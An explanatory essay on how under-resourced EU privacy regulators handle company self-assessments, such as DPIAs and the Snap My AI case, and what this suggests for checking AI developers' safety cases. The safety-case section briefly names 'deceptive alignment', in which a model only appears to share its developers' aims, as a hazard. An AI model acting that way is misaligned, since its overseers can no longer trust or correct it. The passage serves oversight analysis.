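# Checking AI developers' safety cases: what under-resourced privacy regulators can and cannot teach

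## How a regulator comes to rely on a company's own assessment

In regulation, a self-assessment is a company's written judgement that its conduct or product meets a legal or safety requirement. Regulators rely on self-assessments when they oversee more activity than they can inspect, or activity that the company understands better than they do. European privacy law has relied largely on self-assessment since May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Every EU country has a data protection authority (DPA), an independent public body that enforces privacy law against businesses, hospitals, ministries and anyone else who handles personal data on any scale.

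AI oversight is moving towards a similar arrangement. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, document their own tests and safeguards. In the EU, they report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. Some have also promised safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Whoever receives these documents has to decide how far to believe them. DPAs have faced that decision for years, mostly with too few staff, so their record is an obvious place to look for lessons.

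### From permission to accountability

Under the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, organisations had a general duty to notify their DPA that they were processing personal data, and DPAs authorised some processing of sensitive data before it could begin. EU legislators dropped the general duty in the GDPR because, according to *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement* (reproduced on GDPR.eu), notification was a burden on everyone and did not always improve protection. They wanted the law to concentrate on processing likely to put people at high risk.

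Money and staffing were both factors in the reform. When the European Commission proposed it in *Safeguarding Privacy in a Connected World* (2012), the Commission estimated that ending general notification would save companies €130 million a year in administrative costs. It also acknowledged that some national authorities could not perform their enforcement tasks satisfactorily, and notifying an authority in that position does little to protect people.

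The replacement was the principle of accountability, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had already put in its privacy guidelines in 1980. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body made up of Europe's DPAs, drafted a version for EU law in its *Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability* (2010). Under that draft, a company must take appropriate and effective measures to comply with the law and must demonstrate to the authority, on request, that it has done so. The GDPR now contains both duties, and the Hellenic DPA's *The accountability principle* describes the result as a new compliance model in which the company must prove its own compliance.

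The measures include an inventory of data processing, staff training, a complaints procedure and internal or external audits. The Working Party wanted companies to scale them to the risk. A firm that keeps a staff directory might need to show little more than its information notices and basic security, while a firm trying out a new biometric device might have to produce a full privacy impact assessment. The GDPR made this written risk analysis, which it calls a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), compulsory before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to be high-risk.

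The biggest change in moving from a permission system to accountability was the order of events. The company no longer waits for the regulator's decision before acting. It assesses its own plan, records the assessment and goes ahead, and the regulator may or may not ask for the record later.

The Working Party saw this as a gain for regulators. Companies would have evidence ready, and authorities could be "more selective and strategic" about where they directed their effort. Authorities could also act immediately against a company that failed to produce its evidence, even if it had broken no other rule. The Working Party also cautioned that a company may adopt measures, verify them and still break the law. Good records therefore create no legal presumption of compliance, although an authority may consider them when setting a penalty.

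In interviews for *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, several officials at data protection authorities regretted that they no longer authorise the processing of sensitive data, and linked the change to difficulty in advising researchers. Others said they had no resources to open investigations on their own initiative. A duty to show evidence on request has little force if the authority seldom asks for it.

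France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, is a small example of how far the shift can go. Websites in France may measure their audience without asking visitors for consent if the measuring tool does nothing else. The CNIL used to judge which tools qualified. *CNIL launches audience measurement solution consent evaluation program*, a notice from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reported that it relied on documents submitted by vendors and did not examine the tools. GRIP's *The CNIL moves to self-assessment for consent-exempt analytics solutions* reported that the CNIL has since left the judgement to the vendors.

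A vendor now answers yes or no to each criterion in the CNIL's *Outil d'auto-évaluation* (2025) and completes a template that begins by declaring the product compliant "according to our self-assessment". It may depart from the CNIL's recommended technical measures if it explains what it does instead. The CNIL invites the vendor to give the document to prospective customers and does not ask for a copy. A sceptical customer could test some of the criteria, such as whether visitors can find a working opt-out link. Others concern the vendor's own servers. The vendor must not pool raw data from several clients or reuse the data for its own purposes, and the customer has to rely on the vendor's statement that it does neither.

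### Audit and attestation

One remedy is to bring in an outsider to check the company's work, but similar names are used for very different kinds of checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the widest term, covering both evaluation and verification. Evaluation means measuring the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as the stated amount of computing power used in training.

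An audit, in the strict sense, is an outsider's test of evidence against a standard that the company being checked did not set. An attestation is an assessor's opinion on whether management's own statements about the company's controls are fair. Accountants treat attestation as one kind of audit, so both are called audits, but what a regulator learns depends on which one was done.

*Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) shows how an attestation can be circular. It examines the outside reviews that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy enforcer, required of Google and Facebook. Management asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable, and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify that it is. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar kind of certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar, records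 its height and then clears it. The certifier confirms that the athlete cleared the bar, but judging the athlete's ability also requires knowing how high the bar was.

Another expert whom Gray quotes gives the example of a company policy requiring strong passwords. A reviewer can check that the policy exists, but must try to set up an account with a weak password to test whether the control works.

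Sources use these terms differently, so it is worth checking what an outsider did before trusting the label. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, for example, uses "assessment" to mean certifying a company against a standard the company set itself. That is close to what attestation means here and much narrower than how Brundage and colleagues use the word. An attestation still has some value, since an outsider has confirmed that certain controls existed and ran all year, but it leaves open whether they were the right controls.

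### What a safety case contains

The safety case comes from engineering. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say it was formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to other fields, including car making and healthcare. They use the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which is essentially a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Because the argument is specific to a setting, a model that is safe enough as a public chat service may not be safe enough with control of a laboratory.

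A safety case has three elements, and a much shortened, invented example shows how they fit together:

- Claim: the public chat version of this model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon.
- Argument: a novice would need the model to know the dangerous steps and to reveal them. The developer filtered those steps out of the training data as far as it could, trained the model to refuse such requests, and runs a filter that blocks answers the training misses. Skilled testers who imitated determined novices got nothing usable.
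- Evidence: records of the data filtering, error rates for the answer filter, and transcripts of the testers' attempts.

People tend to leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI framework for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without the reasoning that connects them. A reader of such a document can't tell whether the results cover every route to harm. When the reasoning is written down, a reviewer can challenge it. In the example, a reviewer could ask whether the testers were as patient as a real attacker would be, whether they tried languages other than English, and whether the filter still runs when a business customer builds the model into its own product.

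A full safety case is far larger. Feakins and colleagues sketch one that starts from the goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this goal by hazard and give two examples: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard they set out controls during development, at deployment and after release, with evidence for each control. Engineers maintain such a document from design to retirement, but Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have mostly written theirs at the end, to justify a release decision. They warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion already reached.

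That danger is greater for a safety case than for a DPIA, because an organisation writing a DPIA has to set out risks, while the author of a safety case argues for a conclusion, often with a product launch waiting on it. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether its model is too risky to release is also competing on speed and market position, which puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early.

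### Two ways for checking to fall short

A regulator that receives self-assessments can fail in two ways. It may make too few checks because it lacks the staff and money to make all the checks it needs to. This is the capacity gap. Or it may check every company and still miss a fault, because the facts that would reveal it are held inside the company or because no available test would bring them out. This is the information gap, the difference between what the company knows and what a checker could find out even with enough staff.

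A simple inspection model keeps them apart. Suppose a company can gain an amount G by overstating how safe or compliant it is, perhaps because it launches earlier or skips an expensive safeguard. The regulator checks the company with probability p. A check uncovers the overstatement with probability d, and the company then pays a penalty F. The expected penalty is p × d × F, and honest reporting pays when

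p × d × F > G.

The model assumes the company cares only about money, weighs gains and losses equally, and keeps G even when the regulator catches it. Real companies also worry about their reputation, which effectively raises F.

Take two invented cases. The penalty is €20 million in both, and the gain from overstating is €2 million.

| | Many firms, few inspectors | Few firms, little visibility |
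|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 10 |
| Checks a year | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of a check (p) | 0.02 | 1 |
| Chance that a check finds the fault (d) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Expected penalty (p × d × F) | €0.2m | €1m |
| Gain from overstating (G) | €2m | €2m |

Overstating is profitable in both cases, but the remedies differ. With 1,000 firms, the regulator would need more than 200 checks a year, ten times its present number. Better inspectors would not be enough, because even a check that never missed would raise the expected penalty only to €0.4 million. With ten firms, the regulator already visits every firm, so more visits would not help. It has to raise d above 0.1, which means detecting things it now misses. Higher fines would work in theory, but the fine would have to exceed €200 million with 1,000 firms and €40 million with ten.

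The Working Party hoped that authorities could be selective. If the regulator with 1,000 firms could tell that the likely offenders were among 50 of them, and spent all 20 checks there, p for those firms would rise to 0.4 and the expected penalty to €4 million, well above the gain. But much of the information it has for picking the 50 comes from the companies' own assessments, so a firm that overstates convincingly will not look like a likely offender.

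In practice the gaps overlap. An inspector who has one afternoon for a file that needs a month will also have a low d, which more staff would raise. The information gap is only what remains after a competent team has had all the time it wants.

A more serious limit of the model is that it applies only to companies that know they are overstating, and many do not. Gray observes that the FTC's privacy cases have usually come from problems that a company overlooked or disclosed poorly, and seldom from deliberate wrongdoing. She adds that a review built on management's assertions will rarely uncover such blind spots. Management cannot make assertions about a problem it has not noticed. Brundage and colleagues find the same weakness in AI, where developers have only a limited ability to anticipate the risks of what they build, whatever their incentives.

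A fine does little to deter a mistake that a company doesn't know it is making, though it gives the company a reason to look harder. A good review can still find the mistake. Brundage and colleagues cite tests that British and American government institutes ran on AI models before release, which found safety problems that the developers then fixed. For such mistakes, F and G matter much less, and the value of checking depends mainly on whether anyone competent looks (p) and whether they can see enough to notice what the company missed (d).

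Few companies build frontier AI models, but their regulators could still be as short of staff as the privacy authorities. Checking a safety case could take a few days or occupy a team of specialists for months, whereas the model treats every check as one unit of work, so its result for ten firms may not apply to AI regulators. The model also leaves out how much of a developer's evidence an outsider can test. Whether AI regulators face the capacity gap, the information gap or both depends on how much work each check takes and how much of the evidence is testable.

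## Staff, money and workload at data protection authorities

Most European DPAs have more money and staff than before the GDPR, but most still say they have too little of both. In 2023, 20 told the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the EU's national authorities, that their funding was insufficient, and 23 said they were short of staff. The interview study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) cites both figures.

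Between June 2022 and June 2023, FRA's researchers held 70 face-to-face interviews with officials from the authorities of all 27 member states. At most authorities they spoke separately to the head, an official who dealt with international cooperation and one who dealt with complaints, investigations or sanctions. The overwhelming majority said their authority had too little money, staff and equipment for its work. Interviewees from only six countries thought their authority had enough staff for its compulsory tasks.

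FRA did not fact-check these statements, and it kept the interviews confidential, so readers can't trace most of the remarks to a country. Officials have an interest in describing a shortage, especially in a study that the European Commission had requested to inform its review of the GDPR. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how a shortage affects the work than of how large the shortage is.

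But some governments have reached the same view. Lithuania's justice ministry audited its DPA's staffing in 2021 and found that the authority would need twice as many people to do everything the GDPR requires. The Dutch justice ministry commissioned three studies, which confirmed that the Dutch DPA was in financial difficulty. Ministries have less reason than the authorities to exaggerate the need, because the state would have to pay for it.

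### Budgets, staff and new duties

The Irish and French authorities are useful to compare because they are now almost the same size. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies that have their European base there. The figures below are for 2025 and come from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the French authority, the CNIL.

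| | Ireland | France |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 295 | 303 |
| Budget | €29.1m | €30.2m |
| New cases (Ireland) or complaints (France) | 16,160 | 20,150 |
| Cases or complaints closed | 11,734 | 18,123 |
| Data breaches reported | 6,521 | 6,167 |

The Irish count of cases includes requests for advice as well as complaints, so the two countries' workloads are only roughly comparable. Budgets are also hard to compare. Estonia's authority, for example, pays for both its data protection and its freedom of information work from the same budget (EDPB, 2022).

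Both authorities grew substantially after the GDPR took effect. According to averages for 2018 and 2019 in *DPAs on the Ground* (Sanchez, 2020), the Irish authority had 125 staff and €13.5 million, the French authority had 208 staff and €18 million, and the Spanish authority had 163 staff and €14.8 million. The UK authority had 593 staff, about as many as the Irish and French authorities have together today.

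Budgets and staff have since grown more slowly, but the workload has kept rising. Ireland's allocation for 2025 rose by about €1 million, or less than 4%, while new cases rose by 45% that year. In France, the CNIL gained five people and €2 million in 2024, bringing it to 298 staff and €28.2 million. Complaints rose by 10% that year, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*. The CNIL's president described the budget as stable at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

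The CNIL says recent EU rules on online platforms, data sharing, political advertising and AI have given it extra tasks, but its staff and equipment have not grown to match. The French government wants the CNIL, whose AI unit has six people, to check for banned AI systems under the EU's AI Act and to supervise many high-risk ones, including systems used in employment, migration and policing.

Officials elsewhere told the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) the same thing about the EU's new border databases, which will hold biometric data on very many travellers. Yet in four member states, the budget authorities refused to give the data protection authority more money, saying its functions had not changed.

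The Irish authority has asked its government for a €10 million budget increase. According to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025), it said that the European Commission had 270 people and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone, while its own 280 staff covered everything on little more than half that budget. The authority was arguing for more money, and the two bodies do different jobs, but the comparison gives an idea of what the EU has been willing to spend when it supervises the largest platforms itself.

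### Complaints come first

The GDPR requires an authority to respond to every complaint. Most of the officials FRA interviewed said they lacked the time and people to do so, and officials at two authorities said they could not meet the requirement with the staff they had.

This obligation largely explains why the rest of an authority's work falls behind. Even trivial complaints take up staff time. If the authority is slow to answer, the complainant may go to court, and FRA found that such challenges were becoming more common and were expensive to defend. When staff are short, managers postpone inspections that the authority planned on its own initiative, because no complainant is waiting for them and the legal risk of delay is small.

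A backlog is forming at the Irish authority. In 2024, it received 581 more cases than it closed. In 2025, it closed 12% more cases than the year before, but received 4,426 more than it closed. The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reported that a quarter of the staff deal directly with complaints. That is about 74 people, and if they handled all the new cases, each would receive about 218 a year, or roughly one every working day. The authority expected to receive more than 20,000 complaints in 2026.

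AI tools seem to have contributed to the rise. The Data Protection Commission says many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer and more complex. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, saw complaints rise from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). Most were inadmissible, but staff had to read them to determine that. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* reported record years at many other authorities.

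To cope with their workload, several authorities group similar complaints and investigate them together. Spain's authority uses automated procedures to help sort complaints by severity. It and Portugal's authority accept complaints only through an online form, so staff do not have to write back for missing details.

Changing what a regulator is required to do can reduce its workload far more. In 2025, the CNIL dealt with 32,262 requests from people seeking to exercise their rights over files they could not access directly. About 80% were left over from 2024 and concerned FICOBA, the national register of bank accounts. FICOBA requests no longer go through the CNIL, which received only 6,999 new indirect requests in 2025.

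### Investigations nobody asks for

Most of FRA's interviewees said that complaints took staff away from investigations that authorities start themselves. They saw this as a serious loss, because people cannot complain about uses of their data they don't know about. One official said that an authority which only handles complaints sees "the tip of the iceberg". Another wanted more inspections in healthcare and telecommunications, where the authority could have prevented many breaches.

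In two countries, travel costs confined investigations to the capital. One official said the authority had asked notaries to carry out inspections elsewhere, but they often lacked the expertise, and its own staff ended up travelling anyway.

Authorities therefore rely on others to alert them to problems. *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances* (Andrews, 2025) describes how regulators came to look at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released its first models in November 2023. Its chatbot became the most downloaded app in January 2025, and consumer groups then asked the Italian and Belgian authorities to investigate. An adviser at Lithuania's authority told Andrews it was "not feasible to track every new AI product on the market".

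Ireland's annual figures give a rough idea of how rarely a full investigation happens. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* says that the authority completed four large-scale inquiries in 2025. Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report* says that 4,218 data protection officers are registered with the authority. Public bodies and certain companies must appoint these officers to oversee their handling of personal data. Many small organisations do not need one, so the law covers far more than 4,218 organisations.

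Even on this low count, the authority completed one large inquiry for about every 1,050 organisations. If it chose them at random, each would wait about a thousand years on average to be examined. The chance of a check in a given year, p in the model above, is about 0.001, a twentieth of the figure assumed for the regulator with 1,000 firms.

That ratio leaves out lighter checks. The authority also completed 275 investigations into electronic marketing, and adding these raises the ratio to about 6.6%. But an investigation into unwanted marketing messages would not normally show whether a hospital protects its patient records.

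The average also obscures sharp differences in p between companies. The Irish authority does not choose whom to investigate at random. The three new inquiries it announced in 2025 concerned TikTok, X and a children's hospital, and it had already fined TikTok €530 million that April for sending European users' data to China. The value of p is high for a platform of that size and close to zero for an ordinary Irish employer that nobody complains about. For the platform, the information gap may matter more. The second TikTok inquiry began after the company itself discovered that some of the data had been stored on servers in China.

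France's CNIL carries out far more inspections, 323 in 2025, although these include document reviews, hearings and online checks as well as visits. At that rate, inspecting France's roughly 35,000 municipalities alone, just once each, would take more than a century.

The CNIL chooses its targets from complaints, the news and a yearly list of priority themes. It plans to devote half of its 2026 checks to data security because reported breaches have risen. This is sensible, though the organisations that report breaches are not necessarily the least secure. Discussing Denmark's use of data to choose its targets, one official told FRA that an organisation with many reported breaches may simply know when it has to report one, and that it might be more useful to "supervise those who we never hear from".

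### Too few technical specialists

An authority that opens an investigation may have no one who can examine the systems. Interviewees from almost ten member states told FRA that their authorities had too few IT experts, and one authority had two. Several authorities recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists who need training on the job.

Officials at eight or more authorities said that technology specialists moved to the private sector after the authority had trained them. One authority had increased its staff by 30% in two years but lost some of the newcomers within a year, mainly over pay. The Irish authority's pay budget for 2025 averages about €66,000 per employee across all staff, from clerks to commissioners. Large technology companies can easily offer an experienced engineer more.

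Contractors fill some of the gaps. Malta's authority uses them for cases that need intensive forensic analysis, and Ireland's has a contract with a company that supplies technical skills. Some officials considered this a temporary solution, since an authority without a larger budget can't keep paying for it.

A shortage of specialists also makes authorities more dependent on what companies tell them. One official said that copying a server during a surprise inspection, to see what data it held, would take technical skills the authority did not have. FRA concludes that authorities without the technology or staff for further audits "must rely on the information provided to them". Most interviewees said their main difficulty was a lack of cooperation from the organisations under investigation. Some organisations delayed their answers or sent poor information, and in many countries the law did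 not oblige them to cooperate.

An authority can lack both capacity and information at the same time. With more money, it could hire someone to read a company's server logs, but that would not help if the company had never kept them.

### Waiting for the lead authority

When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment leads the case. Authorities in other countries can send the lead authority complaints and comment on its draft decision. This "one-stop shop" means a company does not have to deal with 27 separate investigations, but a complaint made in Spain about a platform based in Dublin has to wait for the Irish authority.

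Data protection authorities are handling more cross-border work. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 in 2024, and 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, up from 982. The Irish authority concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 43% more than in 2024, and received 1,015 requests for assistance from other European regulators. Belgium's authority had already warned in 2020, in answers to a European Commission questionnaire quoted by Sanchez, that national companies might be punished while multinationals went unsanctioned for similar conduct, because national cases were much easier to finish.

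Large companies can also afford to fight decisions in court. The Irish authority reported that companies it had investigated brought more litigation in 2025. Cases also reach the EDPB, which can settle disputes between authorities with a binding decision. The EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026) lists 15 EU court cases to which it was a party that year. Meta, its subsidiary WhatsApp or TikTok brought ten of them, and the Irish authority brought three. The EDPB's secretariat has 47 staff, including support staff, and its head said this was no longer enough for the workload.

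Authorities could share the work by investigating together, but they began only five formal joint operations between 2018 and 2023. FRA's interviewees blamed differences in national procedure, the cost of translation and a shortage of staff to lend. Less formal arrangements have worked better. For example, the Dutch, French and Polish authorities helped Lithuania's authority investigate Vinted, a Lithuanian second-hand clothing site.

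EU Regulation 2025/2518, adopted on 26 November 2025, deals with some of these differences by setting common definitions, steps and deadlines for cross-border cases from 2 April 2027. National procedures had differed even on basic points, such as whether a complaint could arrive by ordinary email or needed a signature, and whether an authority could widen an ongoing investigation.

The regulation should reduce the time that authorities lose to such differences, but it does not give them more investigators. In its funding request, the Irish authority said that the new complaint rules, together with the laws on AI and political advertising, would massively increase its workload. Complainants can hold an authority to a deadline, and if staff numbers stay the same, the authority may have to take people off inspections to meet it.

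### Money or priorities

Some critics think authorities could do much more with the resources they have. Thomas (2024) argues this in *Getting the Best Outcomes*, written for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an industry-funded think tank. He was the UK's Information Commissioner from 2002 to 2009.

Thomas counts 22 tasks and 27 powers for authorities in the GDPR and finds no indication of which matter most. He argues that authorities must therefore set their own priorities, and that many have not. A global review he cites found that as many as 65% of authorities may have no published strategy. He would put guidance and engagement with companies first, enforcement second and individual complaints last. Authorities would treat complaints mainly as intelligence and investigate only those of strategic value, and a separate ombudsman might take over the rest.

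Companies have an interest in a regulator that advises more and fines less, so the first part of that ranking deserves some suspicion. Thomas defends it with research from other fields, which suggests that fines rarely change how organisations behave. If that is right, the simple inspection model overstates the effect of a higher chance of being caught. But he also says that enforcement works best against deliberate or repeated offenders, who are the companies the model was built for.

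His view of complaints is harder to dismiss, because many of the officials FRA interviewed also wanted to spend less time on them. The law may partly allow this. One official pointed to a tension between the GDPR's requirement that authorities process all complaints and its provision that they need to do so only as far as necessary. An authority could read the second as permission to answer a minor complaint with a standard letter. FRA recommends common guidance on how to group complaints and decide which to take first.

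There is also some evidence that management matters. At two authorities, legal officers told FRA that they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers considered the resources sufficient. Denmark's authority mapped its internal procedures to find waste, and cut case processing times from between two and four years in 2015 to less than a year in 2022, which freed staff for advice and prevention. Better procedures probably explain only part of the improvement, because the authority's average staff in 2018 and 2019 was 76% higher than in the two years before, according to Sanchez's figures.

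The French and Irish regulators allow another rough comparison because they have almost the same staff and budget. In 2025, France carried out 323 inspections and imposed 83 sanctions, while Ireland completed four large inquiries. According to GRIP's *CNIL issued more than €486m in sanctions during 2025* (2026), 67 of the French sanctions went through a simplified procedure, which suggests that a fast track for easy cases can raise output. But an inquiry into TikTok's data transfers takes far more work than most French inspections, and Ireland has to lead such cases whatever its priorities.

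Fines are an even poorer guide to whether better-funded authorities enforce more. The CNIL's fines rose from €55 million in 2024 to €487 million in 2025 with only five more staff, and one fine against Google made up two-thirds of the 2025 total. PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* (2026) puts all fines by European authorities in 2025 at €1.146 billion, 46% of which came from Ireland's decision against TikTok.

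As well as better priorities, Thomas proposes a modest fee on the organisations that the authorities regulate, because he considers the authorities' resources "pitifully low". One official's account to FRA supports the case for more money: the authority had cut back its guidance work to keep up with complaints and oversight, and resumed it when its budget grew. But as long as authorities must handle complaints and can choose whether to inspect, a small budget increase is likely to be spent on the complaints backlog. A separate ombudsman for complaints would protect inspectors' time, but it would also need funding.

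## Privacy impact assessments and how few reach a regulator

The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the fullest account of its own risks that the GDPR requires an organisation to write. Authorities see very few of them. An office with a complaints backlog may welcome that, but the organisation that wrote the DPIA determines whether the office sees it, by judging how much risk remains.

### Writing a DPIA

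Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR, whose formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), set out the procedure. The general test is whether the processing is likely to put people at high risk, particularly if it uses new technology, but some kinds always need a DPIA:

- automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them
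- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, or of criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places.

Each authority publishes a list of other kinds of processing that need a DPIA, and may publish a list of kinds that do not. One DPIA can cover several similar projects.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to put facial recognition cameras at its doors to spot known shoplifters. It must describe what the cameras record, where the images go and why it wants them. It must consider whether the system is necessary and proportionate, for instance whether extra guards would be enough. It must assess the risks to shoppers, such as a false match that gets an innocent person thrown out. It must also list its safeguards, perhaps a guard who checks every match and software that immediately deletes everyone else's image.

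If the chain has a data protection officer, it must ask for that officer's advice, but Article 35 does not oblige it to follow it. It should also seek shoppers' views "where appropriate", and it can limit this to protect its commercial interests. No director has to sign the DPIA, and the chain does not have to publish it or send the authority a copy. The chain keeps the document on file and reviews it if the risk changes. The authority can order the chain to hand over the DPIA, but it must first know that the document exists.

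### The rating that decides who sees it

The exception is prior consultation under Article 36, which requires an organisation to consult the authority before it starts if the DPIA shows that the processing would be high-risk without safeguards. Regulators read this more narrowly than its literal wording, which could cover nearly every DPIA because only high-risk processing requires one. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* says the duty applies when high risks remain after the organisation has added its safeguards. If the supermarket rates its cameras high-risk without safeguards and medium-risk with them, it can switch them on without consulting the authority.

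If the rating stays high, the chain must send the authority the DPIA, with details of the plan's purposes and safeguards. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more if the case is complex. It can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its other powers, which include banning the processing. National law may also require the authority's permission for some public-interest work, such as social protection or public health.

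A rating of "medium" therefore lets the organisation launch now, while "high" means waiting up to 14 weeks for an answer that might be no. The people who choose the rating work for the organisation that wants to launch. They can choose the convenient rating without being dishonest, because likelihood and severity are matters of judgement and a reasonable person could often put either a step higher or lower.

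Officials told FRA that they receive very few requests for prior consultation and see few DPIAs of any kind. According to FRA, they concluded that many organisations did not understand the risks they were taking, above all when developing AI systems. They did not think requests were rare because safeguards had left little high risk.

That explanation is plausible, but the officials were badly placed to test it. An authority does not know how many DPIAs companies have on file. It cannot distinguish an organisation that dealt with its risks properly from one that understated its risk rating or never wrote a DPIA, because none of them contacts the authority.

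Some organisations deliberately avoid contacting the regulator. One official told FRA about a public body that built a data system without consulting the regulator because it feared a "no". The official said public authorities would "rather develop and deal with consequences later". In some member states the consequences are mild, since the regulator can make recommendations to public bodies but can't fine them.

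Consultation is also a limited check. Officials said they could not judge some risks without visiting the site, which they could do only in an inspection after the processing had begun. They also kept their advice general, because a complaint might later force them to investigate a system they had helped to design.

One official preferred the regulatory sandbox, in which an organisation tests a new system under the authority's guidance. The official's team had gone through an algorithm in detail with a project's data scientists and learned things it "would never have known otherwise". A sandbox shows the authority far more about a system than a DPIA does, but it takes up scarce technical staff. Ordinary consultations also need staff, and officials at several authorities said the deadline forced them to put consultations first. A large increase in consultations would therefore probably delay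 inspections further.

### Snap's chatbot

The UK kept the GDPR's rules on DPIAs when it left the EU. A case involving Snap, the American company that runs the messaging app Snapchat, shows what can happen when the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads one. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). In February 2023 Snap released My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers. It opened the chatbot to all UK users on 19 April.

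The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account. Snap finished its first DPIA three days before the February launch. In March it asked the ICO for a meeting, which took place the day after the chatbot became available to everyone. When the ICO informally requested the DPIA in May, Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and offered to answer general questions the ICO had published for AI developers. The ICO then issued a formal order. Snap sent a version dated the day it was sent, followed by three older versions with redactions. The ICO had complete copies of all four by 5 June.

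In all four versions, Snap rated harm to users aged 13 to 17 as "probable", its severity as "significant" and the overall risk as "high". It still rated the risk "high" after safeguards, and marked that remaining risk "accepted". On that assessment, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launching, but it did not. Teenagers made up about 35% of the chatbot's daily UK users in the weeks before the general release.

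The ICO found a good deal more to criticise, at this stage provisionally:

- Snap gave its risk ratings as single words, without reasons.
- It wrote that the risks were "compounded" for teenagers, but the two versions it wrote before the general release listed no safeguards specifically for them.
- It did not clearly explain how it used conversations for advertising or how long it kept different kinds of data.
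- It said that internal policies virtually eliminated the risk of anyone tracking conversations, but did not say what the policies were.
- It did not clearly describe the sensitive data it was likely to receive. The ICO cited Snap's own log of problems with the chatbot's answers as evidence that it was processing data on ethnicity and sexual orientation.

Three of the versions also counted an on-screen warning against sharing sensitive information among the safeguards. Snap later moved that warning from the notice shown to new users to a support page, and the DPIAs did not explain why. Someone who read only the DPIAs would have had no reason to doubt that the warning was still in place.

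In October 2023 the ICO proposed to make Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until Snap had written a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied. This would have restored the old system of asking the regulator for permission, for that one product.

Snap replied that the "high" rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that meetings just before the launch had put the remaining risk to teenagers at medium, that someone had recorded it wrongly, and that the team had copied the error into each new version. The ICO remarked that Snap had repeated this important error four times despite describing its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous". But it accepted the explanation, and so found that Snap had not broken the duty to consult.

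Snap also wrote a fifth DPIA, which was much better. It traced the data step by step between Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertising. It gave reasons for each rating, listed safeguards that Snap had considered and rejected, and assessed the risks to teenagers separately. It rated none of the remaining risks as high. In May 2024 the ICO ruled that this version met the law, dropped the proposed order and imposed no fine.

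Snap also rewrote the notice for new users and told the ICO that parents could now switch the chatbot off on a teenager's account. The ICO's attention did some good, but it came after millions of people already had access.

The ICO's approval means that Snap had made a proper assessment, but mostly leaves open whether the assessment was right. For example, the ICO took no position on Snap's argument that people would if anything be "more tentative" with My AI than with other online services. It also did not examine whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data, and made no finding on the chatbot's wider compliance. This approach follows an English High Court ruling that the decision quotes. Under that ruling, an organisation must use reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry, and fails if its approach is "demonstrably false" or clearly lacking.

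Even the improved ratings are open to dispute, because a company has plenty of freedom in choosing what it rates. For the risk that teenagers would see unsuitable content, Snap combined "probable" and "significant" into a "high" risk before safeguards. For sensitive data, it combined the same two words into "medium". The ratings may still be consistent, because "probable" in the second case described the chance that Snap would receive such data rather than the chance of harm.

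Much of Snap's trouble with the ICO came from the word "high" in its assessment. If Snap's staff had written "medium" from the start, as the company says they meant to, the ICO would have had no case on consultation, however thin the rest of the document was. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market. A less scrupulous company might learn only to avoid rating its risks "high".

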